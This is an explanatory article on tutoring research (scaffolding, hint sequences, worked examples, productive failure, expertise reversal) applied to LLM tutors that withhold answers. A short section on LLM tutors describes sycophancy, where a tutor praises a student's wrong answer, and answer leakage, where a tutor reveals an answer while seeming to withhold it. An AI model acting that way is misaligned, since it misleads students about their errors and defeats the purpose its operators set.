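# Scaffolding versus answer-giving in tutoring: what research on hints and worked examples predicts about LLM tutors that withhold solutions

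## What do scaffolding, hints and worked examples mean?

Scaffolding is temporary help that lets a learner do a task they could not yet do alone. The tutor adjusts the help as the learner progresses, then withdraws it. Hints are one form of this help. Another is the worked example, a problem shown with every step of its solution for the learner to study. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how much help learners need and what kind. Their findings have a new use now that many tutoring programs built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are instructed to offer hints and questions and withhold the answer.

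A student has to solve 5x − 3 = 2x + 9 and does not know what to do with x on both sides. Researchers call this an impasse, a point where the learner's knowledge does not lead to a correct next step. A tutor could reply with any of the following.

- A question: "What could you do to both sides so that x appears on only one of them?"
- A hint: "Start by getting rid of the 2x on the right."
- The bare answer: "x = 4."
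- A full worked solution: "Subtract 2x from both sides. The sides are equal, so they stay equal if you take the same amount from each, and now x appears only on the left: 3x − 3 = 9. Add 3 to both sides so that the x term stands alone: 3x = 12. Divide both sides by 3: x = 4. To check, put 4 back in: both sides come to 17."

The bare answer and the worked solution both disclose that x = 4, so a rule such as "never reveal the solution" forbids both. The bare answer lets the student fill in a blank without resolving the original difficulty, but the worked solution shows the step the student was missing and a reason for it, and a student who reads it carefully can use both on the next equation. Beginners often learn more, or faster, from studying solved problems than from solving the same problems unaided, which psychologists call the worked-example effect. Help that benefits beginners stops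 helping, or even harms, learners who know more, and this limit is called the expertise reversal effect.

### What a tutor does when scaffolding

"Scaffolding" got its technical sense from *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976), in which an adult tutor helped thirty children, aged three to five, build a pyramid out of 21 interlocking blocks. According to *Scaffolding Analysis* (Sherin, Reiser and Edelson, 2004), the children first played freely for five minutes. The tutor then showed them how pairs of blocks fit together and pointed out important features of the pieces. Once a child had started, the tutor helped as little as possible, stepping in only when the child ran into difficulty or stopped working.

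Wood and colleagues called this process scaffolding because it let a child or novice do something that "would be beyond his unassisted efforts". A finished pyramid was not the point. As Stone (1998) explains in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, a builder needs the same scaffold again for the next similar building, whereas the child should need less and less help with the same task, because the tutor is supporting the child's understanding of it. Stone lists six kinds of help that Wood and colleagues identified:

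- recruiting the child's interest
- reducing the "degrees of freedom", which means simplifying the task so that the child has fewer things to manage at once
- keeping the child working toward the goal
- highlighting the features of the task that matter most
- controlling frustration
- demonstrating an idealised version of the solution

The list includes demonstration, so scaffolding never meant only withholding solutions. Wood and colleagues went further and held that "comprehension of the solution must precede production", meaning that a learner must be able to recognise a solution before producing one.

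Demonstration without other support can work badly. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) cite a 1975 study in which Wood and Middleton watched adults teach young children to assemble a puzzle. Three of the adults relied almost entirely on assembling the whole puzzle in front of the child and then asking the child to do the same, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". Children gained most from tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward.

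### Contingent help and fading

Wood and his co-workers turned "just enough" into a rule called contingent tutoring, in which the tutor gives more specific help after a failure and less specific help after a success. *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring* (Wood and Wood, 1999) describes how a human tutor follows this rule. When a learner seems to be in trouble, the tutor offers help at once. If the learner does not understand that help, the tutor gives more explicit instruction. The tutor withholds the answer at first, but after about three increasingly explicit cues, gives it or physically carries out the next step. When the learner succeeds, the tutor helps less, and much of the time only confirms correct steps.

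Withdrawing support is called fading. In a series of worked examples, fading means leaving out more and more of the steps, so the learner has to supply them. Fading also keeps the term "scaffolding" from covering every kind of aid. Sherin and colleagues observe that a calculator lets a student do more than they otherwise could, and that if every such aid counts as a scaffold, paper and pencil may have to count too. Several of the definitions they collected therefore require that the learner eventually do the task without the support.

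Wood and Wood built the contingent rule into QUADRATIC, a program that taught 14- and 15-year-olds to expand expressions such as (x + n)². It had five levels of help, from general feedback up to a demonstration of the next step. After a level 3 hint, the program would next offer level 2 if the student made a successful move, or level 4 if the student asked for more help. Students had to ask for help because the program couldn't tell when they were lost, as a human tutor often can from a face or a silence. Wood and Wood knew this was a risk, since lower-achieving students may be less aware that they need help, or more reluctant to seek it.

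The evidence that contingent help teaches better is weaker than its fame suggests. Much of that fame rests on a 1978 experiment by Wood, Wood and Middleton, in which 32 three-year-olds worked on a block puzzle in four groups of eight. One group got contingent help, one got only demonstrations, and one got only spoken instruction. In the fourth, the tutor alternated between the most and the least explicit help regardless of how the child was doing. The contingent group did best when the children later worked alone. Stone calls the result ambiguous because the experimenters had not measured how well the children could do the puzzle before teaching began.

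Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the experiment in a preregistered study of 285 three-year-olds and found that contingent help gave no advantage in the children's later independent performance. The education writer Carl Hendrick reports in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that the other three groups did about as well in the replication as in the original 1978 study. Only the original contingent group did better than its counterpart, and its eight children had attempted the task far more often than the children who got contingent help in the replication. Those eight may simply have been unusually keen.

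Results with three-year-olds may not carry over to older learners. Smit suggested to Hendrick that children of that age may have trouble keeping their attention on a task they share with an adult. Stone describes a 1993 experiment in which Day and Cordon taught 64 third-graders about a balance scale. The children who got contingent help learned faster and retained what they learned better. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit objects that teachers received scaffolding as a simple step-by-step plan, when the hard part is timing and dosage, but she does not conclude that it fails altogether. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. Adjusting help to the learner still seems a sensible aim, but "one level up after a failure, one level down after a success" is not a proven way to do it.

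### Hint sequences and the assistance dilemma

Before LLMs, developers built graded help into intelligent tutoring systems, which are programs that follow a student's steps and give feedback and hints based on a programmed model of the subject. The Cognitive Tutors, a well-known family of these systems, grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Such systems commonly organise their help as a hint sequence, a series of hints for one step, each more specific than the last. *Hint sequence*, a glossary entry from the learning research centre LearnLab, describes the usual arrangement. A student who asks for help gets a hint with buttons under it, including one that shows the next hint, with a label such as "Explain more", and one that returns to the problem. The last hint, called the bottom-out hint, states the step or its answer.

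In one Cognitive Tutor algebra problem, the student must write an expression for a quantity that starts at 67 and grows by 2.5 with each unit of time, t. Hints for a step like this might first prompt the student to identify which quantity changes and its starting value, then how much each unit of time adds. The last hint, "Enter 2.5t+67.0", gives the bare answer, but only after the student has had several chances to work it out.

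LearnLab's *Clicking through hints* describes students who press the hint button too fast to read the hints, stop at the bottom-out hint, and type in the answer it gives. Researchers call this help abuse, a term that also covers asking a tutor repeatedly until it gives the answer.

A designer could stop students from clicking through the hints by deleting the bottom-out hint, but students who can't understand the earlier hints would then have no further help. In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, two researchers who worked on the Cognitive Tutors, named the general problem of when to give students help and when to withhold it the "assistance dilemma". According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, students who get less help have to generate and construct knowledge for themselves, but they may flounder, become frustrated and waste time. With more help, they get information they would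 not have come up with on their own, but they may engage less with the material or fail to form lasting memories of it.

LearnLab describes the dilemma as central to the "education wars" between advocates of direct instruction and advocates of discovery, and does not expect either side to be right in every case. It sees more promise in specifying the dimensions along which help can vary, then finding the best level for a given goal and a given state of the student's knowledge. Because help varies along more than one dimension, the four replies to the stuck student cannot be neatly ranked from least to most help. For example, "x = 4" gives away more of the result than the hint does, but less of the method.

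### Why performance with help is not learning

Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, distinguish performance from learning. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it, and it goes up and down with temporary conditions. Learning is a relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour that supports long-term retention and transfer. All four replies could end with the student writing down x = 4, and the bare answer gets them there fastest, so a teacher who looked only at the finished exercise might mistakenly rate that reply the most helpful.

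Their review covers many experiments in which performance during practice did not match learning. In one from 1969, people practised climbing a ladder, some with plenty of rest between attempts and some with little. The rested group climbed more rungs during training. On a later test, once the tiredness had gone, the other group had caught up, so they had been learning even though their training scores showed little of it. In other experiments, the conditions that produced the most errors during practice also produced the most learning. Learners tend to take good performance during practice as a sign that they have learned, and may come to prefer the worse way of studying.

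To find out what a student has learned, then, a researcher has to give an unassisted test, which the student takes without the tutor. Straight after the lesson, it shows what the student can do alone at that moment, which may not last. A delayed test, days or weeks later, measures retention, which Pan and Bjork (2020) define as the maintenance of knowledge and skills over time. A transfer test measures whether the student can apply that knowledge and those skills in situations that differ from those in the lesson. For example, the student who solved 5x − 3 = 2x + 9 might get an equation with brackets, or a word problem that leads to one.

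Wood and Wood's study of QUADRATIC combines these measures. Students expanded (x + n)² on paper before and after each of two sessions with the program, and again about four weeks later. To test transfer, the researchers had the students work on (x − n)² and (x + n)³ within the program. Because hints were still available, a correct answer alone would have been little evidence of transfer, so the researchers also considered how the students asked for help.

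Researchers usually report the difference between two groups on such tests in standard deviations (SD). They divide the gap between the groups' average scores by the spread of the scores, which lets them compare results from different tests. An effect of 0.5 SD would lift a student from the middle of the group to about the 69th percentile. The effects that Hendrick quotes from the 1978 block experiment, between 3.25 and 5.69 SD, are so much larger that they are hard to believe, which is another reason to suspect chance in groups of eight.

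### Tutors built on language models

An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, then trained further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. An LLM tutor is an LLM used as a teacher. Developers often set one up with little more than a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation that the student normally does not see. In it, a developer might tell the model to ask one question at a time and never to state the final answer. Some developers also train the model further for tutoring. An answer-withholding tutor is an LLM tutor that has been instructed or trained not to state the solution to the student's problem.

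Such instructions work against the model's training, in which people compare alternative replies to the same request and developers adjust the model to produce more of what those people prefer. Someone who asks a question usually prefers the reply that answers it fully and at once. The raters rarely find out whether the person who asked could solve the next problem alone. Their preferences therefore track performance, in Soderstrom and Bjork's terms, and a model trained on them will tend to answer directly.

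For a tutor, this creates a risk of over-helpfulness, the tendency to do the learner's work when the learner would gain from doing it. This differs from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose the student adds 2x to the left side instead of subtracting it, gets 7x = 12, and insists that this is right. A sycophantic tutor congratulates them, confirming the error without revealing the answer. An over-helpful tutor writes out the whole solution, which may be entirely correct, before the student has tried anything.

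A tutor can also reveal an answer while appearing to withhold it. Asking "Have you tried x = 4?" is answer leakage, the disclosure of an answer or decisive step that the student was meant to produce. Even when a tutor does withhold the answer, the student may not act on its questions or hints. Researchers use the word uptake for the degree to which a student acts on them. If the tutor asks "What could you do to both sides?" and the student replies "just tell me", there has been no uptake.

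## When does leaving the answer out help a learner?

The phrase "hint-withholding effect" covers several separate results rather than a single, established effect. The results come from different settings, including students memorising word pairs, physics students working with a tutor, and school classes inventing a formula before their teacher shows them the standard one. Researchers held back one word in some studies, the tutor's explanations in others, and in others a whole lesson, which came later. Evidence for one kind of withholding therefore doesn't automatically support another.

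### Producing an answer instead of reading it

People tend to remember a word better if they produced it themselves than if they read it. Slamecka and Graf (1978) named this finding in *The Generation Effect*. They gave University of Toronto students cards, some of which showed a pair of words, such as "rapid" and "fast". Others showed "rapid" and the letter f, and the student had to come up with the synonym. Either way, students said both words aloud. The synonym rule and the first letter made the missing word so predictable that the researchers could compare memory for the same words, generated or read.

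In the last of their five experiments, 24 students went through 66 rhyming pairs, such as "save" and "cave", generating the second word in half of them and reading it in the rest. Half of the students then tried to recall the second word when shown the first. Over five rounds, they recalled 68% of the words they had generated and 61% of the words they had read. Students remembered generated words better in all five experiments, though the gain in this one was modest.

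Leaving the answer out may help only with the part that the learner produces. In an earlier experiment in the series, students were better at recognising the words they had generated, but no better at recognising the cue words printed beside them. The last experiment did not settle whether the benefit is limited in this way. If the same limit applies to algebra, a student whose tutor chooses every step and leaves only the arithmetic will mostly get better at arithmetic.

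A bigger limitation for tutoring is that the students already knew the words. Slamecka and Graf point out that someone who generates the word "fast" is retrieving it, not learning it. In the rhyming experiment, students produced the wrong word, or none, 0.25% of the time. A student who doesn't know how to solve an equation with x on both sides has no such knowledge to retrieve. According to Bjork, deWinstanley and Storm (2007), the effect extends to trivia questions and mathematical problems, but other researchers found no advantage for arithmetic unless retrieval strategies were involved.

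### Recalling from memory, and other useful difficulties

In retrieval practice, learners recall material they have studied instead of going over it again. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 students read short prose passages. The students then either reread a passage or wrote down as much of it as they could remember, without feedback. Students tested five minutes later recalled more after rereading (81%, against 75% after retrieval practice), but those tested a week later recalled more after retrieval practice (56%, against 42% after rereading).

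Robert Bjork calls conditions like this desirable difficulties, because they make practice slower or more error-prone but improve later retention or transfer. Generation, retrieval practice and mixing different kinds of problem all qualify. In *The shuffling of mathematics problems improves learning*, Rohrer and Taylor (2007) taught college students how to find the volumes of four unfamiliar solids. Students who practised one solid at a time solved 89% of the practice problems, while those who got the four kinds mixed together solved 60%. A week later, the first group solved 20% of the test problems and the mixed group solved 63%. When every problem in a set needs the same formula, students don't have to work out which formula applies. Mixing the problems withholds that information, although all the students in this experiment had already read how to use each formula.

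In Bjork's account, a difficulty is "desirable" only for learners who have enough background knowledge to overcome it, so making a task harder does not always help students learn.

### Getting stuck before the tutor explains

In *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003) studied what happens when a student gets stuck in the middle of a problem, which memory experiments can't show. They analyzed about 125 hours of dialogue between two experienced tutors and 42 university physics students. Each student took a test, solved five problems with a tutor's help, and took the same test again. The test measured each physics principle separately, so the researchers could take a principle that a student had missed on the first test, find where it came up during tutoring, and check whether the student used it on the second test.

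They counted an impasse whenever a student got stuck, made an error, or took the right step while expressing doubt. The results for four of the principles are below.

| What happened during tutoring | Cases | Student used the principle on the second test |
|---|---|---|
| The student reached an impasse | 62 | 33 (53%) |
| The tutor applied the principle | 14 | 3 (21%) |
| The student applied it with no sign of doubt | 19 | 2 (11%) |

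This is a correlation, since nobody randomly assigned students to get stuck, and 14 cases are not many. Also, most of the cases in the bottom row came from one problem about two blocks sliding down a slope together. It asked for the acceleration of "the two-block system", which gave away that students should treat the blocks as one object. Sixteen students did so without hesitation, and none of them used the principle on the later test. A heavily leading hint could likewise get students to write a correct step without learning the principle.

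VanLehn and colleagues expected explanations to work best after an impasse, when students know they need them, but their data did not support this. For two of the principles, they compared impasses at which the tutor explained with impasses at which the tutor did not, and found no reliable difference, though with so few cases they could easily have missed one.

For the other two principles, certain explanations were associated with learning. One principle was that an object slowing down accelerates in the direction opposite to its motion. All 15 students who had missed this rule on the first test also made a mistake during tutoring on a problem about a descending lift that was slowing down. Those whose tutor then stated the rule in general terms were more likely to use it later. The other principle was a formula for distance, and here longer explanations did worse. None of the eight students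 whose tutor derived the formula mathematically learned it, compared with half of the 14 whose tutor skipped the derivation.

VanLehn and colleagues suggest that a tutor let the student reach an impasse, prompt them to find and explain the right step, and give a short explanation only if they try and fail. They based this proposal on their results but did not test it. The tutor would also still disclose a lot. The tutors in the study always pointed out errors that students had not noticed, and the students had already covered the physics in class that term.

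### Tutors who prompt instead of explaining

Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001), in *Learning from human tutoring*, tested more directly how much explaining a tutor can leave out. Eleven tutors each taught an eighth-grader about the human circulatory system from an 86-sentence text, however they liked. They explained a great deal, often before the student showed any sign of needing it. A week later, each tutor taught a different student, and the researchers told them to hold back explanations and feedback and instead use prompts such as "Could you explain or put this in your own words?"

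The tutors complied, cutting their explanatory statements from an average of 327 per session to 7 and their pieces of feedback from 94 to 44. The students talked much more, making 375 statements per session instead of 206, and the sessions still lasted about 1.8 hours. On the test afterwards, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four types of question. On the easiest type, the prompted students scored 65% and the others 64%. On the hardest, which asked students to apply what they had learned to questions about health, the prompted students scored 41% and the others 31%.

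With only 11 students in each group, the study could not show that the two methods work equally well, and even that ten-point gap may be chance. Being told the answer also had a benefit that is not visible in the overall scores. In the ordinary sessions, some tutors happened to state the answers to questions that later appeared on the test. Their students earned 75% of the available points on those questions, compared with 44% for students whom the same tutors had only prompted. The prompted students must have made up the difference on questions whose answers no tutor had stated. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that working something out may teach more than hearing it explained.

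The prompted students still had information to work with. They had the text in front of them throughout, and about 73% of the tutors' prompts were specific to the subject, such as "What does blood do?" The researchers included no group that only read the text, but they cite an earlier study with a very similar text, in which students who received prompts scored 0.37 SD higher than students who read the text twice.

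A student who has only a tutor's questions to work from is in a weaker position. VanLehn and colleagues raise this problem when comparing the two studies, because their physics students never consulted a text during tutoring. They think prompts with no content probably fail whenever a student cannot produce an adequate explanation alone.

### Trying a problem before the lesson

In productive failure, a method that the learning scientist Manu Kapur introduced in 2008, students first work on a problem that nobody has taught them to solve. They usually fail, and then a teacher shows them the solution.

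Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, describe a 2012 study in which Kapur compared classes of ninth-graders in Singapore, 133 students in all. Some classes spent 40 minutes, without guidance from the teacher, trying to devise a formula to show which of three footballers had scored most consistently over 20 seasons. Groups came up with six solutions on average, but no group found the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The teacher then compared the students' solutions with one another and worked through the standard formula.

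The other classes had the same teacher and the same four 50-minute periods, but they learned the formula from worked examples before trying the football problem. On a test the next day, the classes that had tried the problem first did better on questions about why the formula works and on problems about a related concept they hadn't been taught. They calculated standard deviations about as well as the others.

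Both groups received the full solution, and Kapur and Roll attribute the benefit to "delaying information". They think the early attempt shows students what their existing knowledge can and cannot do, which helps them understand the features of the standard solution when they see it. The football problem was designed for this purpose. Its three players had the same average and the same range, so a student who tried either measure would find that it could not distinguish them. Students could therefore check their ideas against the data, even though the teacher did not comment on them.

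A 2021 meta-analysis by Sinha and Kapur, which Kapur and Roll summarise, covered 166 comparisons and more than 12,000 participants. Students who tried problems before being taught outscored those taught first by 0.36 SD on conceptual understanding and transfer, and did about as well on procedures. The advantage rose to as much as 0.58 SD when researchers followed Kapur's design closely. *When Productive Failure Fails*, an analysis of 95 comparisons from 57 studies, also points to departures from the design as a reason for disappointing results.

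That explanation warrants some caution. In the meta-analysis, the studies that followed the design most closely were mostly classroom comparisons, in which the two groups could differ in more than the order of teaching. Strictly controlled experiments tended to follow the design loosely, so the effect of following it is hard to separate from the effect of weaker experimental control. Two randomised experiments, with 64 and 71 participants, also had contrary results. Participants who received instruction first did better on problems like the ones taught, and in the second experiment, where the material had more interacting parts, they also did better on transfer problems.

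Age matters too. Among second- to fifth-graders, the average result slightly favoured instruction first. Kapur and Roll recommend reserving the method for three to five central concepts a semester, and they say it brings no advantage for "manipulating algebraic variables". The student facing 5x − 3 = 2x + 9 might benefit from a long struggle if they don't understand what an equation means, but probably not if they only need practice rearranging one.

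### Answers that students can see before they try

A student who pastes a homework question into a chatbot can read the answer before trying to work it out. Researchers studied an earlier version of this problem in programmed instruction, where students teach themselves in small steps, each with a question and its answer. In the early 1970s, Richard Anderson, Raymond Kulhavy and Thomas Andre gave college students a computer-run lesson of this kind on diagnosing heart attacks from electrocardiograms. Students who saw each correct answer only after responding learned more than students who could look at it first.

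In a 1977 review, Kulhavy used the term "presearch availability" for how easily a learner can find the answer without working through the material. When it is high, students can copy, so a correct response no longer shows that they have read or understood anything. Experiments on generation also support withholding the answer. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* reports that learners retained more when they produced answers themselves than when they copied or read them.

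Anderson, Kulhavy and Andre's result supports controlling when the answer appears. The students who learned more also saw every answer, but only after they had committed to their own.

### Conditions for withholding to work

In nearly all of these studies, the learners who benefited had made a real attempt. They had produced the word, recalled the passage, chosen a formula or put a sentence about the heart into their own words. Withholding an answer lets students make such an attempt but doesn't ensure that they do. A student who waits for the next hint, or follows a cue as obvious as "the two-block system", may finish the problem without making one.

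Learners also need enough knowledge to attempt something sensible. The Toronto students knew their synonyms, and the physics students had covered the principles in class. Even the Singapore students, who had never come across the standard deviation, could use averages and graphs to invent their own approaches.

Learners need more correction when their attempts fail more often. Slamecka and Graf's students made almost no errors, so there was little to correct. Roediger and Karpicke's students benefited without feedback, but they could already recall most of what they had read. No group in Kapur's study found the standard formula, and the teacher's explanation was an essential part of the method. The students least able to produce a solution therefore most need to see one eventually, and the worked-example effect suggests that it may be better to show beginners the solution at the start.

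## When does seeing a full solution teach more than solving?

In the 1980s, the psychologist John Sweller and his co-workers collected evidence that beginners often do better when someone else solves half the problems for them. For much of the twentieth century, many mathematics educators had believed that students learn to solve problems mainly by solving a lot of them. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) quotes a professor who said so in 1959, and early research on chess experts, which attributed their skill to practice, seemed to support this view.

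### The algebra experiments

The best-known evidence comes from Sweller and Graham Cooper's *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985), which reports five experiments on rearranging equations. The first compared Year 9, Year 11 and university mathematics students. The more experienced students were better at recalling equations they had seen and telling apart equations that looked alike but needed different solutions. Sweller and Cooper took this as a sign that skill in algebra depends on having many schemas, which are structures in memory that let someone recognise a familiar type of problem and recall the moves it needs.

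The other four experiments tested whether worked examples help students acquire this knowledge. One group worked through pairs of similar equations, studying a solution to the first and then solving the second. The comparison group had to solve both equations in each pair. Everyone then took a test.

Sweller and Cooper controlled for study time in their fifth experiment. According to the researcher Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper, students who had studied examples took about half as long to solve similar problems on the test and made a fifth as many errors. But they had no advantage on problems that differed even modestly from the ones they had studied. A student who has studied a solution to 5x − 3 = 2x + 9 might therefore solve 7x − 4 = 3x + 8 quickly but have no advantage on an equation with brackets.

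Atkinson and colleagues review ways that later researchers found to make examples more widely useful. In 1991, Reed and Bolstad taught college students to solve word problems about people working at different rates. Students who saw a simple example and a complex one outscored students who saw only one example, even when the single example came with a written procedure. Catrambone found that students did better on unfamiliar problems if the examples grouped solution steps under labels. The wording of a label mattered less than its presence, perhaps because any label prompts students to ask why those steps belong together.

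### Why searching for a solution gets in the way

Sweller offered an explanation in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), the founding paper of cognitive load theory. As Matuschak summarises it, expertise consists largely of having schemas, and the way beginners solve problems may make schemas harder to acquire.

The argument starts from working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment and has room for only a few things. An experienced student looks at 5x − 3 = 2x + 9, recognises the type and recalls what to do, which takes up little of that room. A beginner has no schema to recall and falls back on a general method called means-ends analysis:

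1. Compare the equation with the goal, which is to have x alone on one side and a number on the other.
2. Pick out a difference, such as the 2x on the right.
3. Look for a move that would remove the difference, and work out what the equation would then become.
4. Decide whether the new equation is closer to the goal, and if it isn't, try another move.

A beginner searching for a solution has to keep in mind the equation, the goal, the difference between them and the possible moves. The search may well produce the right answer, but to learn the method, the student also has to notice that equations with x on both sides form a type that calls for collecting the x terms on one side. Searching leaves little working memory for noticing this, so a student can arrive at x = 4 and have to search again on the next equation. A student who reads a worked example doesn't need to search, and can pay attention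 to which move goes with which kind of equation.

Geometry experiments that Tarmizi and Sweller published in 1988 fit this account. The researchers first used worked examples that separated the diagram from the explanation. Students who studied these did no better on a later test than students who had solved problems, and they took longer to finish it. When Tarmizi and Sweller wrote the explanations into the diagram, the examples worked better than problem solving. Matching the separate text to the diagram had presumably used up the working memory that the example should have freed. So a full solution can fail to help because of its layout, even if every step is correct and clear.

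However, researchers can't observe cognitive load directly. They usually infer it from results like these or ask learners to rate their own mental effort, which makes the theory hard to prove wrong.

### How much examples help in mathematics

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 results from 55 studies of students from elementary school to college. On average, worked examples raised mathematics performance by 0.48 SD. They helped both when students were first learning a skill and when they were practising it. Correct examples alone helped more than incorrect examples, in which students study a mistake, or a mixture of the two.

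Results varied widely around the average. In an earlier version of the analysis, a poster with the same title by Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues (2022), the average was 0.43 SD, but individual results ranged from −1.80 to 4.66 SD, and 41 of the 185 were negative. The team estimated that about 94% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. None of the features they examined at that stage, including the type of example, the students' level and the topic, reliably explained those differences. The later findings about which kinds of example work best are therefore less certain than the finding that examples help on average.

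### Why some students get little from an example

Printed solutions rarely give a reason for every step. In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues studied how college students with no background in physics dealt with these gaps in worked examples. Some students worked out their own reasons for the unexplained steps, which Chi's team called self-explanation. These students later solved more problems, judged their own understanding more accurately, and looked back at the examples less often as they worked.

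In a 1997 study, Alexander Renkl found two kinds of successful self-explainer. Some students predicted the next step before reading it, then checked their prediction. Others worked out what each part of the solution was for and which principle it relied on. Most students did neither and spent very little time on the examples. Renkl described their approach as passive or superficial. Such a student may learn little more from a full worked solution than from the bare answer.

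Both studies observed what students did of their own accord, so the better students may have explained more because they already understood more. Renkl and colleagues provided some evidence against this in 1998. They trained half of a group of learners in self-explanation for about 15 minutes, using an example on compound interest, while the other half practised thinking aloud. The trained learners then explained more, by about two standard deviations, and did better on transfer problems.

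It is less clear that just asking students to explain each step gives the same benefit. In the analysis by Barbieri and colleagues, worked examples had a smaller effect when they came with self-explanation prompts, but that comparison is between different studies, which may have differed in other ways. A 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues compared learners who had to self-explain with learners who didn't. According to Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), self-explanation added an average of 0.79 SD when students were studying a text, 0.48 SD when solving problems and 0.36 SD when studying worked examples. So prompts probably help with worked examples, but less than with texts or problem solving.

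Whether explaining an example helps students learn may depend on the kind of example. Atkinson and colleagues describe a 1994 study in which Nathan, Mertz and Ryan trained students to explain examples to themselves. The training helped with algebra story problems but not with solving an equation for an unknown, and the researchers concluded that purely procedural examples leave students little to explain. Explaining an example to another person can even hinder learning. When Renkl paired students and had one explain the solutions to the other, the listeners tended to learn more than the explainers, who often struggled with the role if they had never tutored anyone.

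### From a full example to a problem

Another way to keep students from skimming is to leave part of the solution for them to complete. Here is one equation at three stages of fading.

- Full example: "Solve 4(x − 1) = x + 11. Multiply out the bracket: 4x − 4 = x + 11. Subtract x from both sides so that x appears only on the left: 3x − 4 = 11. Add 4 to both sides: 3x = 15. Divide both sides by 3: x = 5."
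- Faded example: "Solve 4(x − 1) = x + 11. Multiply out the bracket: 4x − 4 = x + 11. Subtract x from both sides so that x appears only on the left: 3x − 4 = 11. Now finish the solution."
- Problem: "Solve 4(x − 1) = x + 11."

In a real lesson, the numbers would change at each stage so that students couldn't copy. The faded version does the difficult part for the student and leaves two familiar steps. The next version might also leave out the subtraction of x, and the one after that might leave out the bracket step too.

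Atkinson and colleagues report a 1999 study in which Robin Stark left blanks in worked examples, had students say what was missing, and then told them whether they were right. Compared with students who read complete examples, these students explained more, spent less effort rereading and paraphrasing, and were better at applying the methods to new problems. Fred Paas had found no difference between complete and incomplete examples in 1992, but testing this was not the main purpose of his study.

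The timing of practice also matters. In 1993, Trafton and Reiser taught students programming with six examples and six matching problems. Students who solved each problem straight after its example were faster and more accurate on later problems than students who studied all six examples first. A tutor can therefore show a full solution to one problem and still leave the student to solve a matching one.

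### What changes as learners gain knowledge

Examples lose their advantage as learners improve. Kalyuga and colleagues (2001) gave apprentices in mechanical trades either worked examples to study or problems to solve. Inexperienced apprentices did better on later tests after studying examples, and they rated the mental load as lower. Once apprentices had more experience, those who solved problems did better. Cognitive load theory offers an explanation for this pattern, called the expertise reversal effect. Learners who already know how to solve a type of problem don't need to search for a method, so studying an example only adds the work of reading and processing familiar steps. Practice also makes a familiar method fast and automatic for experienced learners, which reading can't do.

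*A cornerstone of adaptivity* (2025), by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, is the most recent meta-analysis of the effect and covers 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports that learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by 0.505 SD, and learners with a lot did better with less, by 0.428 SD. The pattern was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few of the studies involved primary schools. "Support" here includes more than worked examples, so these figures can't show exactly when a student should stop reading solutions. They also don't separate beginners from experts at a fixed point, because prior knowledge is a matter of degree.

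The reversal may not happen in every subject. *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* cites research on legal and medical cases in which advanced learners, like novices, benefited from examples, possibly because skills without fixed rules take longer to master. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* mentions an exception even in mathematics, a study in which examples of mathematical argument especially helped students with more prior knowledge.

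Knowledge may also determine which kind of example works. In *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples*, Tithi, Tian and colleagues (2025) divided 155 computer science undergraduates at an American university into three groups that practised logic proofs with a computer tutor. Each group got ordinary problems mixed with one kind of example. The control group clicked through complete solutions. The second group got "buggy" examples and had to find and correct errors that the tutor had not marked. The third got "guided" examples, a type of faded example that showed every statement in the proof but left out some of the links between them, with hints for filling these in.

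All the students then solved six proofs without hints. On a 100-point score that combined speed, accuracy and length of proof, the buggy and guided groups both averaged about 72 and the control group about 68. The researchers also split the students by pretest score, and the table shows how often each group applied the rules of logic correctly on the final proofs.

| Type of example | Less prior knowledge | More prior knowledge |
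|---|---|---|
| Complete | 71.8% | 74.4% |
| Buggy | 71.1% | 82.6% |
| Guided | 78.7% | 79.7% |

Buggy examples helped only the students who knew more. The others may not have known enough to recognize a wrong step, which would also explain why incorrect examples do worse on average in the meta-analysis by Barbieri and colleagues. When students failed to fix a bug, their next action was another failed attempt 51% of the time, while students who made a mistake with guided examples asked for a hint 44% of the time.

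Tithi and colleagues conclude that guided examples suit beginners, but the gain over the control group was nearly as large for students who knew more (5.3 percentage points, against 6.9). Only the gain for the less knowledgeable students met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, and each subgroup had only about 26 students. The buggy and guided groups also spent roughly 40% longer on the training problems than the control group, which may account for part of the benefit. Every group solved ordinary problems too, so the study compares ways of presenting an example rather than examples with problem solving.

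### The dispute over minimal guidance

In 2006, Paul Kirschner, Sweller and Richard Clark used the research on worked examples to attack a group of teaching methods: discovery learning, inquiry learning and problem-based learning, in which students learn a subject by working on realistic cases. *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* argued that all of these make beginners search for solutions, which ties up working memory without leading directly to learning. The three made the case again in 2012 in *Putting Students on the Path to Learning*, whose subtitle calls for "fully guided instruction".

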